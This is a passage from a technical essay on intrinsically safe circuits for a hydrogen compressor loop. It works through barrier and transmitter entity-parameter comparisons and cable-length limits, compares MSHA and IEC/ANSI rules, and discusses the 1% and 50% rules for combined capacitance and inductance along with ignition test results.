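| Capacitance | 83 nF | 72 nF: passes | 92 nF: fails |
| Inductance | 4.1 mH | 0.3 mH: passes | 0.4 mH: passes |

The 300 m loop passes all five comparisons. The barrier's certificate may give an Lo somewhat below the calculated 4.1 millihenries, but that would not change the result. The rule that halves Co and Lo in some loops does not apply because the transmitter's inductance is negligible.

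With 400 m of cable, the capacitance rises to 12 + 80 = 92 nanofarads, which is 9 too many. The integrator can find the greatest permitted length by working backwards from Co:

(83 nF − 12 nF) / 0.2 nF per metre = 355 m.

The inductance would not reach its limit until the cable was about 4,100 m long, so only capacitance limits how far this transmitter can be from its barrier. Control Design recommends slightly overestimating the cable length when the exact distance is unknown. The length should include all the cable that installers will lay, including vertical runs and slack, and may be much longer than the distance on a site plan.

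The 400 m loop fails the comparison but would not necessarily ignite hydrogen. Co includes a safety factor of 1.5 on voltage, and the loop uses up part of that margin. The certificates therefore no longer show that the loop is safe to the required standard, and the integrator has no authority to accept a smaller margin.

### Repairing a loop that fails

The integrator has several ways to make the 400 m loop pass:

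| Change | Total capacitance | Co | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 92 nF | 83 nF | Fails |
| Use cable with a guaranteed maximum of 150 pF/m | 72 nF | 83 nF | Passes |
| Shorten the cable to 350 m | 82 nF | 83 nF | Passes |
| Use a transmitter with a Ci of 2 nF | 82 nF | 83 nF | Passes |
| Use a source with a Uo of 25.2 V and a Co of 107 nF | 92 nF | 107 nF | Passes |

Looking up the actual cable data is the cheapest option, since it may require no physical change. The loop passes at 400 m if the manufacturer guarantees no more than 177 picofarads per metre. If the cable is already in the ground and the manufacturer has no figures, measuring a sample may establish that the cable meets this limit. The 2010 edition of Part 25 had an annex on testing cable parameters, but the IEC removed it from the third edition.

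Shortening the cable may mean finding a more direct route or moving the barrier closer to the compressor, if the barrier's certificate allows the new location. A transmitter with a lower Ci helps only a little, because the cable accounts for 80 of the 92 nanofarads. Even a transmitter with no capacitance could be at most 415 m from the barrier.

A lower-voltage source makes more difference. A source with the limits of R. Stahl's 25.2 V isolator would meet the transmitter's limits on voltage, current and power, and permit 475 m of cable at the default capacitance. The integrator would have to check separately that the lower voltage is enough to run the transmitter.

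A barrier with the same voltage and a higher resistance would not help. Doubling the resistance to 600 Ω would halve Io and Po, but the permitted capacitance depends on the voltage, so Co would stay at 83 nanofarads. The IIB limit of 650 nanofarads would allow more than 3 km of cable, but the gas at the compressor is hydrogen, so the IIC limit applies.

If the loop fails on voltage, current or power, changing the cable cannot fix it, because the barrier and transmitter are incompatible at any distance. The integrator has to replace one of them or have the complete loop assessed in more detail.

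### When inductance limits the length

Cable inductance matters more in circuits with a low voltage and a high current. Consider a 9 V source with a resistance of 30 Ω, feeding a different device that has no inductance of its own. Its Io is 300 milliamps, more than three times that of the 28 V barrier. With the factor of 1.5 on current and an ignition energy of 40 microjoules,

Lo = 2 × 0.000040/0.45² = 0.0004 H, or 0.4 millihenries.

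At 1 microhenry per metre, the cable would reach this limit at about 400 m. The low voltage permits a large capacitance, so inductance would be the tighter restriction.

The integrator can then compare the cable's ratio of inductance to resistance, Lc/Rc, with the Lo/Ro on the source's certificate. The formula that gave 54 microhenries per ohm for the 28 V barrier gives 53 for this source. The 2019 draft allows a default of 30 microhenries per ohm for the same conventional cables, if Io is no more than 3 A. Since 30 is less than 53, the cable's inductance is acceptable at any length, though its capacitance still counts towards Co.

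The draft also lets the integrator calculate the ratio by dividing 1 microhenry by the resistance of one metre of cable, counting both the outgoing and the returning wire. A resistance of 0.05 Ω gives a ratio of 20 microhenries per ohm. A cable with thicker wires might have a resistance of only 0.015 Ω per metre, giving a ratio of 67, which is above the limit. Thicker wire, which an installer might choose to reduce voltage loss, can therefore make a cable fail this comparison, though the cable might still pass the ordinary comparison with Lo if it is short enough.

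### The level of protection for the whole loop

Even when a loop passes the comparisons, the number of faults it can withstand depends on its level of protection, which is the lowest level among its parts. Part 25 gives the example of an ia field instrument powered through ib associated apparatus. The combination is an ib system, as is an ib instrument with an ia source.

Each certificate guarantees its limits only up to a certain number of faults. An ib barrier delivers no more than its Uo after one fault, but might deliver more after two. The assessor who judged the ia transmitter safe with two internal faults assumed that the applied voltage would stay below Ui, which the barrier may no longer ensure. If the barrier is ia and the transmitter is ib, the barrier still limits the voltage after two faults, but two faults inside the transmitter could produce a spark or a hot component. Neither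 combination is reliably safe with two faults in the same item, so neither qualifies as ia.

The level can differ between parts of a system, and in a mine it can change during operation. Part 25 describes a system that is level ib while it runs on external power. If the ventilation fails and the external power goes off, the system could continue at level ia on its own battery.

An integrator can count faults across the loop as a whole instead of relying on the separate limits, but this requires full information about the circuits, including details of the internal design that the entity method does not normally require. The 2019 draft describes counting faults this way as less stringent than applying them to each item, but acceptably safe.

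### Checks beyond the five comparisons

A loop can pass every comparison and still be unsuitable for its location. The transmitter's gas group and temperature class must suit the place where it is installed. A temperature class is a code for the highest temperature a device's surfaces can reach. The barrier needs a gas group because its limits depend on the gas, but it needs no temperature class if it is outside the hazardous area. Different parts of one system can have different gas groups and temperature classes.

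The surroundings must also match the certificate. The normal range of air temperature is −20 °C to +40 °C, and the integrator must document any part specified for use outside it. The air around a transmitter beside a hot compressor could be above that range even if the loop meets its electrical limits.

The 2019 draft also has the integrator consider faults within cables, the separation of terminals, and earthing. The totals must include the capacitance and inductance of any additional components in the loop, such as a surge suppressor that protects the transmitter from lightning. On the 300 m hydrogen loop, a suppressor with more than 11 nanofarads would push the total capacitance above Co.

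### The descriptive system document

The integrator records the assessment in a descriptive system document, which Part 25 requires for every intrinsically safe system. It has to include the technical justification for the combination, not only a statement that the loop is safe. For the hydrogen loop, with a barrier and a transmitter both certified to level ia, it might contain the following:

| Required content | Entry for the hydrogen loop |
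|---|---|
| Block diagram of all apparatus and wiring | Barrier, cable and transmitter, with their types and connections |
| Gas group, level of protection, equipment protection level, temperature class and ambient temperature range | IIC and ia, with the remaining ratings from the certificates |
| Requirements for the wiring | No more than 71 nF in the cable, which allows 355 m at 200 pF/m |
| Earthing and bonding points on which safety depends | The barrier's earth terminal and its connection to the plant's earth |
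| Confirmation of any simple apparatus | None in this loop |
| Result of the assessment | The five comparisons, with the values used |
| Unique identification | A document number |

The equipment protection level is a separate code, such as Ga, that grades equipment by how likely it is to ignite the atmosphere. The document also has to state what may connect to the ordinary side of the barrier, normally by giving Um. For the cable, it must give both the values and their source, so that a later reader can tell whether the 355 m limit depends on a default or on data for one manufacturer's cable.

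The descriptive system document covers one particular system and records its designer's choices, whereas a control drawing covers a product and comes from its manufacturer. In the United States and Canada, according to Control Design, the control drawing has to be available before the product goes on sale, so that a designer can check a proposed circuit. Under the European edition of Part 25, any special conditions for the system also belong in the descriptive system document. Instructions for a single item stay with that item.

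The clause in Part 25 that requires the document does not specify who should write it. According to a note, the standard is for the system's designer, who could be a manufacturer, a specialist consultant or a member of the plant's staff. Since 2020 the designer has not had to sign the document. A plant that buys its barriers, transmitters and installation work from different companies would be wise to name the responsible person in its contracts, because each company could otherwise reasonably assume that another had done the calculation.

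Control Design describes the document as a reference for the initial sign-off and for later audits and maintenance. It would be useful in maintenance if, for example, the transmitter failed after ten years and a technician replaced it with a newer model. If the new model had the same limits on voltage, current and power, but a Ci of 22 nanofarads instead of 12, the 300 m loop would still pass, with a total of 82 nanofarads against a limit of 83. A 340 m loop that passed with the old transmitter would now total 90 nanofarads and exceed the limit. The new transmitter would still work normally, so a functional test would not reveal the problem.

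## Why comparing limits is normally enough

The five comparisons for the hydrogen loop take a few minutes, and they replace a laboratory examination of the barrier, cable and transmitter together. They are a sound replacement only if five premises are true:

1. Whether the loop can ignite the gas depends on a few quantities that a laboratory can measure.
2. The source stays within its limits whatever the integrator connects to its field terminals.
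3. The certificates and the system document account for every path by which energy can pass between the parts.
4. The integrator can work out the loop's totals from the values of its parts, and a smaller value is never more dangerous than a larger one.
5. The loop in service is the loop in the document.

Many detailed requirements in the standards exist to keep one of these premises true. An AI system assembled from separately assessed parts would need equivalents of all five.

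### A few measurable quantities

*An Evaluation of the Relative Safety of U.S. Mining Explosion-Protected Equipment Approval* (Calder, Snyder and Burr, 2017) breaks the definition of intrinsic safety into three questions: how much energy ignites the gas, which abnormal conditions count, and how to define the mixture.

Experts used the spark test apparatus to answer the question about energy. For abnormal conditions, they settled on two unlikely faults. The answer about the mixture came partly by luck, because certifiers already sorted gases into groups for testing explosion-proof enclosures, and researchers found that the same groups matched how easily a spark ignites each gas. According to Calder and colleagues, these answers are universally accepted, and the world's two-fault standards differ only in detail.

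A few numbers are enough because whether gas ignites at a broken wire depends on the spark, regardless of who made the instruments. The spark depends on what the circuit can deliver at that point. A source limited by a resistor behaves at its terminals like a fixed voltage in series with a resistance, so Uo and Io describe it completely. For the barrier on the hydrogen loop, dividing 28 V by 93 mA gives the 300 Ω resistance. Capacitance and inductance account for stored energy, and Po accounts for heating.

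The numbers can be used to predict ignition only under conditions like those of the experiments behind them. Testers established the hydrogen limits with gas mixed with air, so the limits do not apply to a vessel enriched with oxygen. The five comparisons also leave out some forms of energy. For example, a strong beam of light from an optical fibre can ignite gas, and the IEC covers that hazard in a separate standard, Part 28.

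### A source that keeps to its limits

*Intrinsically Safe Systems* (Calder, Snyder and Burr, 2018) explains that a laboratory assesses a barrier without considering any particular field device. This is possible because any steady load that supplies no energy of its own falls between an open circuit and a short circuit, so no such transmitter can push the barrier beyond 28 V or 93 milliamps. A field device that fed power from its own battery into the wiring would be a second source, and the barrier's certified limits would not cover the combined output.

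For a field device, the manufacturer typically chooses Ui, Ii and Pi as part of the design, and the laboratory works out Ci and Li from the finished product.

### Two certificates that rely on each other

Each certificate is conditional on the other item. The barrier's limits rule out a dangerous spark only if the capacitance connected to it stays within 83 nanofarads. The transmitter's Ci of 12 nanofarads is reliable only if the source stays within 30 V. This could look circular, as if each item is safe because the other is.

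The argument is not circular, because the barrier's voltage does not depend on the capacitance. Its diodes hold the voltage to 28 V whether the wiring has 10 nanofarads or 10,000. Too much capacitance would make a spark more dangerous, but it would not raise Uo. The transmitter's capacitance likewise depends on its own construction, not on which approved source feeds it. The integrator can therefore reason in one direction:

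- The barrier delivers no more than 28 V, whatever the load.
- Since 28 V is below 30 V, the transmitter's certificate applies and its capacitance is 12 nanofarads.
- With 60 nanofarads of cable, the total is 72, which is within the barrier's limit of 83.

No step relies on a later one. A hypothetical pair of products shows what could happen otherwise. Suppose a source delivers 28 V with up to 50 nanofarads connected, but 32 V with more. Suppose the device connected to it has a capacitance of 12 nanofarads at up to 30 V, but switches in another 88 nanofarads above that. Both certificates would be accurate, and the pair would pass the comparison, because 28 V is less than 30 V and 12 nanofarads is less than 50.

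Yet the pair could also settle at 32 V and 100 nanofarads. The high capacitance would keep the voltage high, and the high voltage would keep the capacitance connected. A brief disturbance might put the pair in this state. Formal contracts for software components have to exclude the same kind of circular dependence.

### Energy paths outside the certificates

Entity parameters apply to particular terminals. If energy reaches the field wiring by another route, the five comparisons will not reveal it. The standards set a limit on some of these routes, such as Um for the ordinary side of the barrier, and make others so unlikely that an assessor may ignore them. Most of the rules on separation and insulation are there to make such routes unlikely.

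The 2019 draft of Part 25 contains several examples for systems with more than one circuit or with protection against lightning:

| Possible path | Requirement |
|---|---|
| From the cores of a multi-circuit cable to its screen or armour | The insulation withstands 500 V AC |
| From one circuit to another in the same cable | Each core has at least 0.2 mm of insulation, and half the cores together withstand 1,000 V AC against the other half |
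| From one circuit to another in a cable with individual screens | Each screen covers at least 60% of the circuit it surrounds, along the whole cable |
| From one circuit to another in a terminal box | The box keeps the terminals as far apart as Part 11 requires |
| From the loop to the plant's steelwork through a surge suppressor | Less than 10 microamps flows in normal operation |

These voltages are far above the hydrogen loop's 28 V. The tests check that the insulation is sound, and a wide margin makes it less likely that ordinary wear will create a connection nobody considered.

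If the designer has not examined what happens when two circuits in a cable touch, the draft requires a note on the system's block diagram restricting the installer to a cable with individual screens (Type A) or a fixed and protected cable (Type B). Without the note, the installer could choose a cable that invalidates the designer's assumption that the circuits will not touch.

Earthing needs rules because the ground is not at the same voltage everywhere. Suppose an installer earths one of the field wires at the compressor as well as at the barrier. If a fault in other equipment puts the two earths 5 V apart, a 6 Ω wire between them will carry about 0.8 A. That is nine times the barrier's Io, and the barrier's resistor does not limit it.

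The system document must therefore show which points of the loop installers should earth. A surge suppressor complicates this because it connects the loop to the steelwork during a lightning strike, creating a temporary second earth. The draft accepts suppressors that pass almost no current in normal operation, but it requires a documented analysis of the indirect earthing.

### Adding the values, and why less is safer

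The transmitter's capacitance and the cable's both lie across the same two wires, so the integrator adds them. Inductances along the same wire also add. For a long cable, the sum slightly overstates the hazard because it counts all the capacitance as if it were next to the spark, whereas the resistance of the wires slows the discharge from the far end.

The comparisons use only maximum values, so they depend on lower values also being safe. This is easy to accept for capacitance, because a shorter cable stores less energy at the same voltage. A loop that is safe with 72 nanofarads is also safe with 40.

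This also lets an integrator use default cable values, since an overestimate can only make the check stricter. In the United States the recommended defaults are 60 picofarads and 0.2 microhenries per foot, or about 197 picofarads and 0.66 microhenries per metre. Calder and colleagues report that these equal or exceed those of typical cables. The capacitance is almost the same as the 2019 draft's 200 picofarads per metre, but the inductance is about a third lower than the draft's 1 microhenry per metre.

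For other quantities in the loop, less is not always safer. The barrier delivers the most power to a load of 300 Ω, so an upper limit on the transmitter's resistance would not prevent overheating. The certificate avoids this problem by giving only the worst-case power, Po, and the ratio Lo/Ro likewise covers the worst case for the cable's resistance.

A lower voltage on the ordinary side of the barrier can also be more dangerous than a higher one, but the assessor has already allowed for this in setting Um. The laboratory handles such quantities in its assessment, so the integrator normally compares only those for which less is safer. The main exceptions are loops with several sources, or with substantial capacitance and inductance together.

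### Counting faults by part or by loop

An ia loop has to stay safe with any two faults. One way to check this is to examine the complete circuit with every possible pair of faults. The entity method instead assesses the barrier with two faults and, separately, the transmitter with two. Calder and colleagues point out that a loop of two devices has then passed with four faults instead of the required two.

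Counting faults separately in each part is always at least as strict as counting them across the whole loop. Any two faults in the loop are either both in the barrier, both in the transmitter, or one in each. The separate assessments cover all three cases, as well as combinations of three and four faults.

Suppose the barrier in the hydrogen loop has three chains of diodes in parallel, and the transmitter uses three diodes in series to stop an internal capacitor from discharging into the field wiring. Two of the barrier's chains fail open, and two of the transmitter's diodes fail short. The barrier's third chain still limits the voltage to 28 V, and the transmitter's third diode still blocks the capacitor. Despite these four faults, the values on both certificates are still correct, so comparing them is still valid.

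Counting faults separately for each part can also take less work. If 10 components matter in the barrier and 20 in the transmitter, the whole loop has 435 possible pairs of faults. Examining the two parts separately means checking 45 pairs in the barrier and 190 in the transmitter, or 235 in total. Because any barrier pair can occur together with any transmitter pair, those 235 results cover 8,550 combinations of four faults. If the plant later changes the transmitter, nobody has to examine the barrier's 45 pairs again.

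The cost is that the method rejects some loops that are safe. Consider an imaginary source whose voltage rises as its parts fail, and a device that tolerates less voltage as its own parts fail:

| Location of the two faults | Highest voltage from the source | Highest safe voltage for the device | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the source | 32 V | 40 V | Safe |
| One in each | 24 V | 35 V | Safe |
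| Both in the device | 20 V | 30 V | Safe |

This loop is safe with any two faults, so it would meet the requirement for ia if an assessor counted faults across the whole circuit. But each certificate is based on two faults in its own item, so the certificates would give a Uo of 32 V and a Ui of 30 V. The loop would fail the comparison because of a combination that requires at least three faults.

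The 2019 draft also allows the less stringent count across the whole system, but describes comparing separate certificates as the more common method.

Allowing for the extra faults probably adds little protection if failures are independent. If each fault had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, two particular faults would occur together once in a million cases, and four once in a trillion. The stricter count adds more protection when a single cause, such as a lightning strike or a bad batch of diodes, could produce several faults at once.

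### The comparison with American mining rules

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which regulates American coal mines, kept approving whole systems long after other industries had begun certifying parts separately. Electrical equipment must have MSHA approval before anyone may use it in the parts of a mine where methane can collect. The agency's own rules for intrinsic safety are in its *Criteria for the Evaluation and Test of Intrinsically Safe Apparatus* (2008).

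Under these rules, MSHA treats interconnected devices as one apparatus and considers up to two faults anywhere in it. A change to any device requires a new evaluation of the system. Calder and colleagues write that American standards outside mining worked the same way in the 1960s, and that American experts developed the entity concept because approvals were hard to keep up to date. Their account supports other evidence that the concept came from North America.

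By law, MSHA can accept another standard only if it protects miners equally well. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body, therefore compared MSHA's rules with ANSI/ISA 60079-11, the American version of Part 11. *A Comparison of U.S. Mining Industry Criteria for Intrinsically Safe Apparatus*, by Homce, Waynert and colleagues, describes the work, which they completed in 2012.

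They studied only portable equipment, such as radios and gas detectors that one person can carry. They left out wired systems because MSHA and the IEC assess them so differently that the comparison would have become much more complicated. Their study is therefore a test of the rules for individual devices, not of the entity concept. Calder and colleagues give the results for the sections of MSHA's document:

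| Finding | Number of sections |
|---|---|
| Not relevant to portable equipment | 68 |
| Effectively equivalent to the ANSI/ISA standard | 188 |
| MSHA less strict | 44 |
| MSHA apparently stricter | 66 |

The 66 apparently stricter sections covered 28 technical topics. The researchers judged that 17 of these had no effect on safety. The other 11 involved substantial differences, but nobody could establish whether they made miners safer.

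Calder and colleagues tried to settle the matter by finding the original reasons for the requirements. They had some success with two issues, but standards committees had written most of the criteria 40 to 50 years earlier, the supporting data were not in any public archive, and most of the people involved had died or moved on. Engineers can apply such a requirement correctly for decades without being able to show how much safety it provides.

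The clearest difference favoured the ANSI/ISA standard, which applies a safety factor of 1.5 to voltage or current. This is equivalent to a factor of 2.25 on energy, whereas MSHA applies a factor of only 1.5 to energy. In both documents, the factor drops to 1.0 with two faults.

Calder and colleagues illustrate the effect with a 10 V circuit. The ANSI/ISA factor raises the assessment voltage to 15 V, at which the permitted capacitance is about 100 microfarads. MSHA's factor raises it to only 12.25 V, at which about 1,500 microfarads is permitted. The limits differ fifteenfold because the ignition curve is so steep in that range.

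The 2018 paper extended the comparison to wired systems, including the entity concept. It sorted the 68 sections that the earlier study had set aside into nine technical categories. It found the international approach clearly equivalent or stricter in seven categories and MSHA slightly stricter in the other two.

One of those two involves the supply voltage. MSHA adds 20% to the nominal value, while the international standard adds the stated tolerance, normally 10%. Calder and colleagues argue that the international standard's larger safety factor offsets its smaller allowance. For a 24 V supply with no faults or one fault, MSHA's method gives 28.8 V, which its safety factor raises to about 35 V. The international method gives 26.4 V, raised to about 40 V. With two faults, neither method adds a safety factor, so nothing offsets the difference and MSHA's 28.8 V is stricter.

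The other category concerns relays that contain both ordinary and intrinsically safe circuits. MSHA requires a solid barrier between the circuits above 5 A or 100 volt-amperes. The international standard lets the maker double the distance between them instead, up to 10 A or 500 volt-amperes. The authors consider the effect on safety negligible, partly because makers rarely use this option.

Calder and colleagues conclude that the ANSI/ISA standards are at least as safe as MSHA's rules, and that the entity concept would probably make miners safer because it assumes more faults. This is their own opinion rather than an official NIOSH finding, and Calder had helped write the intrinsic safety standards he was assessing. Their argument about faults is still sound for the equipment, because assuming two faults in each device covers every case of two faults in the whole system.

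The argument leaves out the integrator, the person who joins the devices. Under the entity concept, the integrator compares the limits, whereas MSHA examines the combination itself when it approves a whole system. Calder and colleagues note that the ANSI/ISA standards set no qualifications for the integrator's work. They describe most comparisons as simple, but say that devices with several circuits, or loops with more than two items, can need deeper analysis. A mistake in the comparison could cancel the benefit of assuming extra faults.

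### What MSHA has accepted

MSHA's *Testing, Evaluation, and Approval of Electric Motor-Driven Mine Equipment and Accessories* (2024), a rule that took effect on 9 January 2025, lets manufacturers use eight American standards instead of MSHA's own technical requirements. The eight include the American versions of Part 11 and Part 25 for level ia, and one on optical radiation. MSHA cited the 2018 paper as evidence that the two-fault standard protects miners at least as well as its existing rules.

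The agency had also proposed to accept six of the IEC's original standards, but dropped them after an objection from UL, which publishes American versions. UL argued that the IEC standards leave out American requirements on wiring and independent verification. MSHA agreed, although mining companies and equipment makers had supported the IEC versions. UL had a commercial interest in the outcome, but the differences it identified were real.

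Several commenters asked for level ib, the middle level, as well. The manufacturer Eickhoff Bergbautechnik said that intrinsically safe products for underground mines are typically ib, and that operators must switch them off when an explosive atmosphere develops. NIOSH suggested allowing ib where monitors would cut the power automatically. MSHA refused, partly because allowing ib would require changing its other regulations.

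The rule does not give mines the main benefit of the entity concept. MSHA still approves only a "completely assembled electrical machine or accessory", and manufacturers must submit any changes to an approved product. Some companies had asked MSHA to accept certificates from other bodies without further approval. MSHA declined, citing its legal responsibility for miners' safety. It did not claim that comparing entity parameters was technically unsound.

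A manufacturer can now design a mine monitoring system to Part 25 and presumably use the comparison of limits to support its application. But the mine still cannot replace a sensor with another maker's product just because the new one passes the comparison. Calder and colleagues had considered quick replacement of obsolete devices one of the concept's main advantages.

### Keeping the installed loop as documented

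A certificate covers a type of product, so somebody has to check that the units a plant buys still match what the laboratory examined. MSHA notes that the IECEx scheme requires a quality audit every 18 months, while the American programme for recognised laboratories requires at least four factory visits a year. More frequent visits give a factory less time to ship units with an unapproved substitute for a diode or resistor.

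Errors can next occur during installation. Article 504 of the US National Electrical Code requires installers to follow the control drawing, and the equipment must carry the drawing's number to make this easier. Someone could still connect the wrong item. MSHA gives the example of a mine electrician who connects two components, believing they are compatible, when one meets an American standard and the other an IEC standard. The agency says that one or both could fail and cause a fire or an explosion. It also warns that combining European wire sizes with American circuit breakers could leave a circuit with too little protection against excess current. MSHA used these examples of possible errors to explain its decision, and they were not accidents it had investigated.

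Maintenance can introduce errors into a loop that was correct at first:

| Change | What goes wrong | Why the plant may not notice |
|---|---|---|
| A technician fits a newer transmitter with a higher Ci | The total capacitance may exceed Co | The transmitter measures pressure normally |
| The barrier's earth wire comes loose | The diodes can no longer divert a fault current | The signal may continue as before |
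| A technician disconnects a surge suppressor for a 500 V insulation test and forgets to reconnect it | The loop loses its protection against lightning | The suppressor has no role in normal operation |
| An electrician extends the cable without updating the document | The next person to check the loop uses the old length | The signal barely changes |

A loop can still work with any of these errors, so the plant has to look for them. An inspector can compare the part numbers, cable and earth connections with the system document, but if the document is out of date, the inspector might approve a dangerous loop or reject a safe one.

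The surroundings can change even if nobody touches the loop. Queensland, Australia, requires coal mine operators to divide each mine into zones by how much methane is likely to be present. According to Homce and colleagues, equipment needs the highest level of protection above 2% methane, level ib is acceptable between 0.5% and 2%, and equipment may not need explosion protection at all below 0.5%. Operators must mark the boundaries underground and update the plan at the end of every shift. An ib device that was suitable in the morning might be in the wrong zone by evening.

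Safety records offer some evidence of how well these arrangements work. Homce and colleagues reviewed the history of MSHA's rules in the United States and of IEC standards in Australian and South African mines, and found both effective. Dräger told MSHA that it knew of no incident caused by a gap in the standards that the agency proposed to accept, but it sells safety equipment certified to those standards, so its statement carries less weight than an independent review. The review by Homce and colleagues covered portable devices, which have no field cable to extend and no barrier to earth, so it supports the rules for designing equipment but is only weak evidence that plants keep wired loops as documented.

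## Where permitted values cannot simply be combined

The comparison works for the hydrogen loop because one source feeds it, a resistor limits that source, and the transmitter has almost no inductance. If any of these conditions changes, a loop can pass every comparison and still be unsafe. A coil in the transmitter can add energy to a spark that the capacitance is already feeding. A second barrier can double the current. A source that limits its current with transistors can put more power into a spark than a resistor-limited source with the same Uo and Io.

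### Inductance and capacitance in the same spark

Co and Lo come from separate experiments. According to Pepperl+Fuchs' *Type of Protection "Intrinsic Safety"*, a guide from a maker of barriers and isolators, testers found the inductance limits without considering any capacitance in the circuit, and the capacitance limits without significant inductance. Real loops contain both, because the cable itself has capacitance and inductance.

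A capacitor and a coil together can be more dangerous than either alone. The barrier's 300 Ω resistor limits the current from the barrier through a coil to 93 milliamps. But a charged capacitor on the field side of the resistor can briefly drive a larger current through the coil, because its discharge doesn't pass through the resistor.

Suppose a loop has the maximum capacitance and inductance the barrier permits, with an 83 nanofarad capacitor across the field wires and a 4.1 millihenry coil in one of them. When a loose terminal beyond the coil closes, the capacitor discharges from 28 V into the coil while the barrier adds its own current. With no losses in the coil or wiring, the circuit equations give a peak current of about 150 milliamps after roughly 40 microseconds. If the terminal opens at that moment, the coil releases about 47 microjoules. Without the capacitor, the coil would carry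 93 milliamps and release about 18 microjoules. Hydrogen ignited at 40 microjoules in the inductive tests, so a capacitance and an inductance that are each safe alone could together cause an explosion.

### The 1% and 50% rules

Clause 10.1.5.2 of the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive atmospheres, Part 11* (2008), which reproduces the 2006 international text, deals with this problem for linear sources. It distinguishes the capacitance and inductance of the cable, spread along its whole length, from "lumped" values concentrated in components such as the transmitter's capacitors and coils. The integrator compares the lumped values with the source's limits:

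- If the lumped inductance is no more than 1% of Lo, or the lumped capacitance is no more than 1% of Co, both limits apply in full.
- If both lumped values exceed 1%, the integrator may use only half of Co and half of Lo.

The cable does not count in the 1% test. It does count towards the halved limits, as it did towards the full ones.

Both parts of the rule fit the calculation above. Halving both allowances leaves the peak current at 150 milliamps but halves the energy in the coil to 23 microjoules. With the full capacitance and a coil of 1% of Lo, the energy is about 34 microjoules. Both figures are below 40 microjoules. This calculation is idealised and does not come from the standard, which gives the percentages in clause 10.1.5.2 without any measurements or derivation.

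The transmitter has so far had negligible inductance. Suppose the plant replaces it with a model that has the same limits except for an Li of 0.1 millihenries. One percent of Lo is 0.041 millihenries, and one percent of Co is 0.83 nanofarads. The new transmitter exceeds both, so the limits fall by half:

| Quantity | Full limit | Half limit | New transmitter and 300 m of cable |
|---|---|---|---|
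| Capacitance | 83 nF | 41.5 nF | 72 nF: fails |
| Inductance | 4.1 mH | 2.05 mH | 0.4 mH: passes |

The loop passes the ordinary comparison on every line but fails once the integrator applies the rule, which reduces the longest permitted cable from 355 m to (41.5 − 12)/0.2 = 147 m. The loop's inductance causes this 208 m reduction despite being less than a fifth of even the halved limit.

The rule also has an abrupt threshold. With an Li of 0.040 millihenries the plant could keep all 355 m, but with 0.042 it would lose more than half, although nothing in the physics changes so suddenly. The rule is a coarse substitute for testing the actual combination of capacitance and inductance, which the 2006 text lets a laboratory do instead.

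Some repairs also differ from those for an ordinary failure on capacitance. A barrier with the same voltage but a higher resistance did not help the 400 m loop, because Co depends on voltage, but it does help the 300 m loop. A 28 V, 600 Ω barrier has an Io of 47 milliamps, which raises Lo to about 16 millihenries and the 1% threshold to 0.16 millihenries. The transmitter's 0.1 millihenries is then below the threshold, so the full 83 nanofarads is available and the loop passes. However, the barrier would drop 12 V at 20 milliamps instead of 6 V, and the transmitter might not run on the remaining voltage.

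Changing to the 25.2 V isolator fixed the 400 m loop, but it is not enough in this case. The isolator's Co falls from 107 to 53.5 nanofarads, still less than the 72 the loop needs.

### Later limits on the halved values

According to Pepperl+Fuchs, people misunderstood Lo and Co for many years, until the fourth edition of the installation standard, IEC 60079-14, set out the 50% rule clearly in 2007. Some loops approved before then presumably used both limits in full.

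Part 25 also caps the halved value of permitted capacitance at 600 nanofarads for group IIC and 1,000 nanofarads for group IIB. There is no equivalent cap on inductance. The 2013 edition of the installation standard refers to Part 25 but does not state these caps, so an integrator who reads only that standard could miss them.

The caps matter only for low-voltage sources, which have large capacitance limits. For IIC, the cap makes a difference only when Co exceeds 1,200 nanofarads, which happens at source voltages below 12.5 V. For IIB, R. Stahl's type 9167 has a Co of 2,950 nanofarads. Half of that is 1,475, but the cap reduces it to 1,000.

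Pepperl+Fuchs gives an example of a loop that passes despite the rule and the cap. Its source delivers 10.5 V and 13 milliamps, with a Co of 2,410 nanofarads and an Lo of 210 millihenries. The field device has 300 nanofarads and 5 millihenries, both above 1% of those limits, so the rule halves Co to 1,205 nanofarads. The cap for hydrogen then lowers it to 600. The device and 200 m of cable total 340 nanofarads, so the loop is acceptable. The rule is much more restrictive at 28 V, where the cable alone uses most of the allowance.

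The current edition of Part 25, from September 2025, still has a clause on the effect of combined lumped capacitance and inductance. An integrator should take the percentages and caps from that clause rather than from an older guide.

### What ignition tests have shown about combined circuits

In July 2018 TestSafe, an Australian certifier, raised a concern about the guidance on sparks in circuits that combine resistance, capacitance and inductance. IECEx put the matter to its testing laboratories in *Document for discussion at the 2018 ExTAG Cannes meeting* (2018). PTB, Germany's national measurement institute, contributed experiments on one part of the question, how resistance affects capacitive sparks.

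PTB's *Short study on simple capacitive circuits with low decoupling resistance* (2018) explains that the published capacitance limits came from tests with several thousand ohms between the supply and the capacitor. Real barriers often have only a few hundred. PTB repeated the tests in the standard hydrogen mixture with both kinds of resistor. It set each circuit at the limit in the tables without a safety factor, ran 15 trials per circuit, and counted the contacts (quarter-turns of the wire holder) before each ignition:

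| Capacitance and voltage | Average contacts, high resistance | Average contacts, low resistance | Lower voltage needed with low resistance | Average contacts at that voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 nF, 40 V | 440 | 17 | 36 V | 1,389 |
| 272 nF, 28 V | 1,639 | 26 | 25 V | 1,007 |
| 900 nF, 20 V | 370 | 16 | 17.2 V | 1,274 |
| 3,000 nF, 15 V | 2,890 | 189 | 14 V | 1,493 |

At 28 V, replacing a resistance of 32,000 Ω with 156 Ω made ignition about 60 times as likely at each contact. PTB attributes this mainly to faster recharging. With a low resistance, the capacitor recharges while the wire is still sliding across the disc, so each turn produces more sparks that could ignite the gas. The source added little to each spark, because the capacitor's discharge reached several amps.

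Reducing the voltage by a factor of 1.07 to 1.16 brought the ignition rate back to about one in 1,000 contacts, the rate on which the standard's curves are based. A circuit designed with the usual safety factor of 1.5 would therefore keep a margin of about 1.3 to 1.4. PTB knew of no fatal accidents from this cause and proposed no action on existing equipment. That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary ia and ib assessments, but it is weaker for level ic and for ia with two faults, where the safety factor is 1.0 and leaves no margin for the reduction.

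TestSafe found the same results less reassuring, because the 900-nanofarad circuit that passed at 17.2 V had only 54% of the capacitance and 52% of the current that the tables allow at that voltage. The data show that about half of each allowance is acceptable there, which is consistent with a 50% rule covering resistance and capacitance. They do not show that anything more would fail, because PTB fixed the capacitance and lowered the voltage until the circuit passed, and did not try larger capacitances at 17.2 V.

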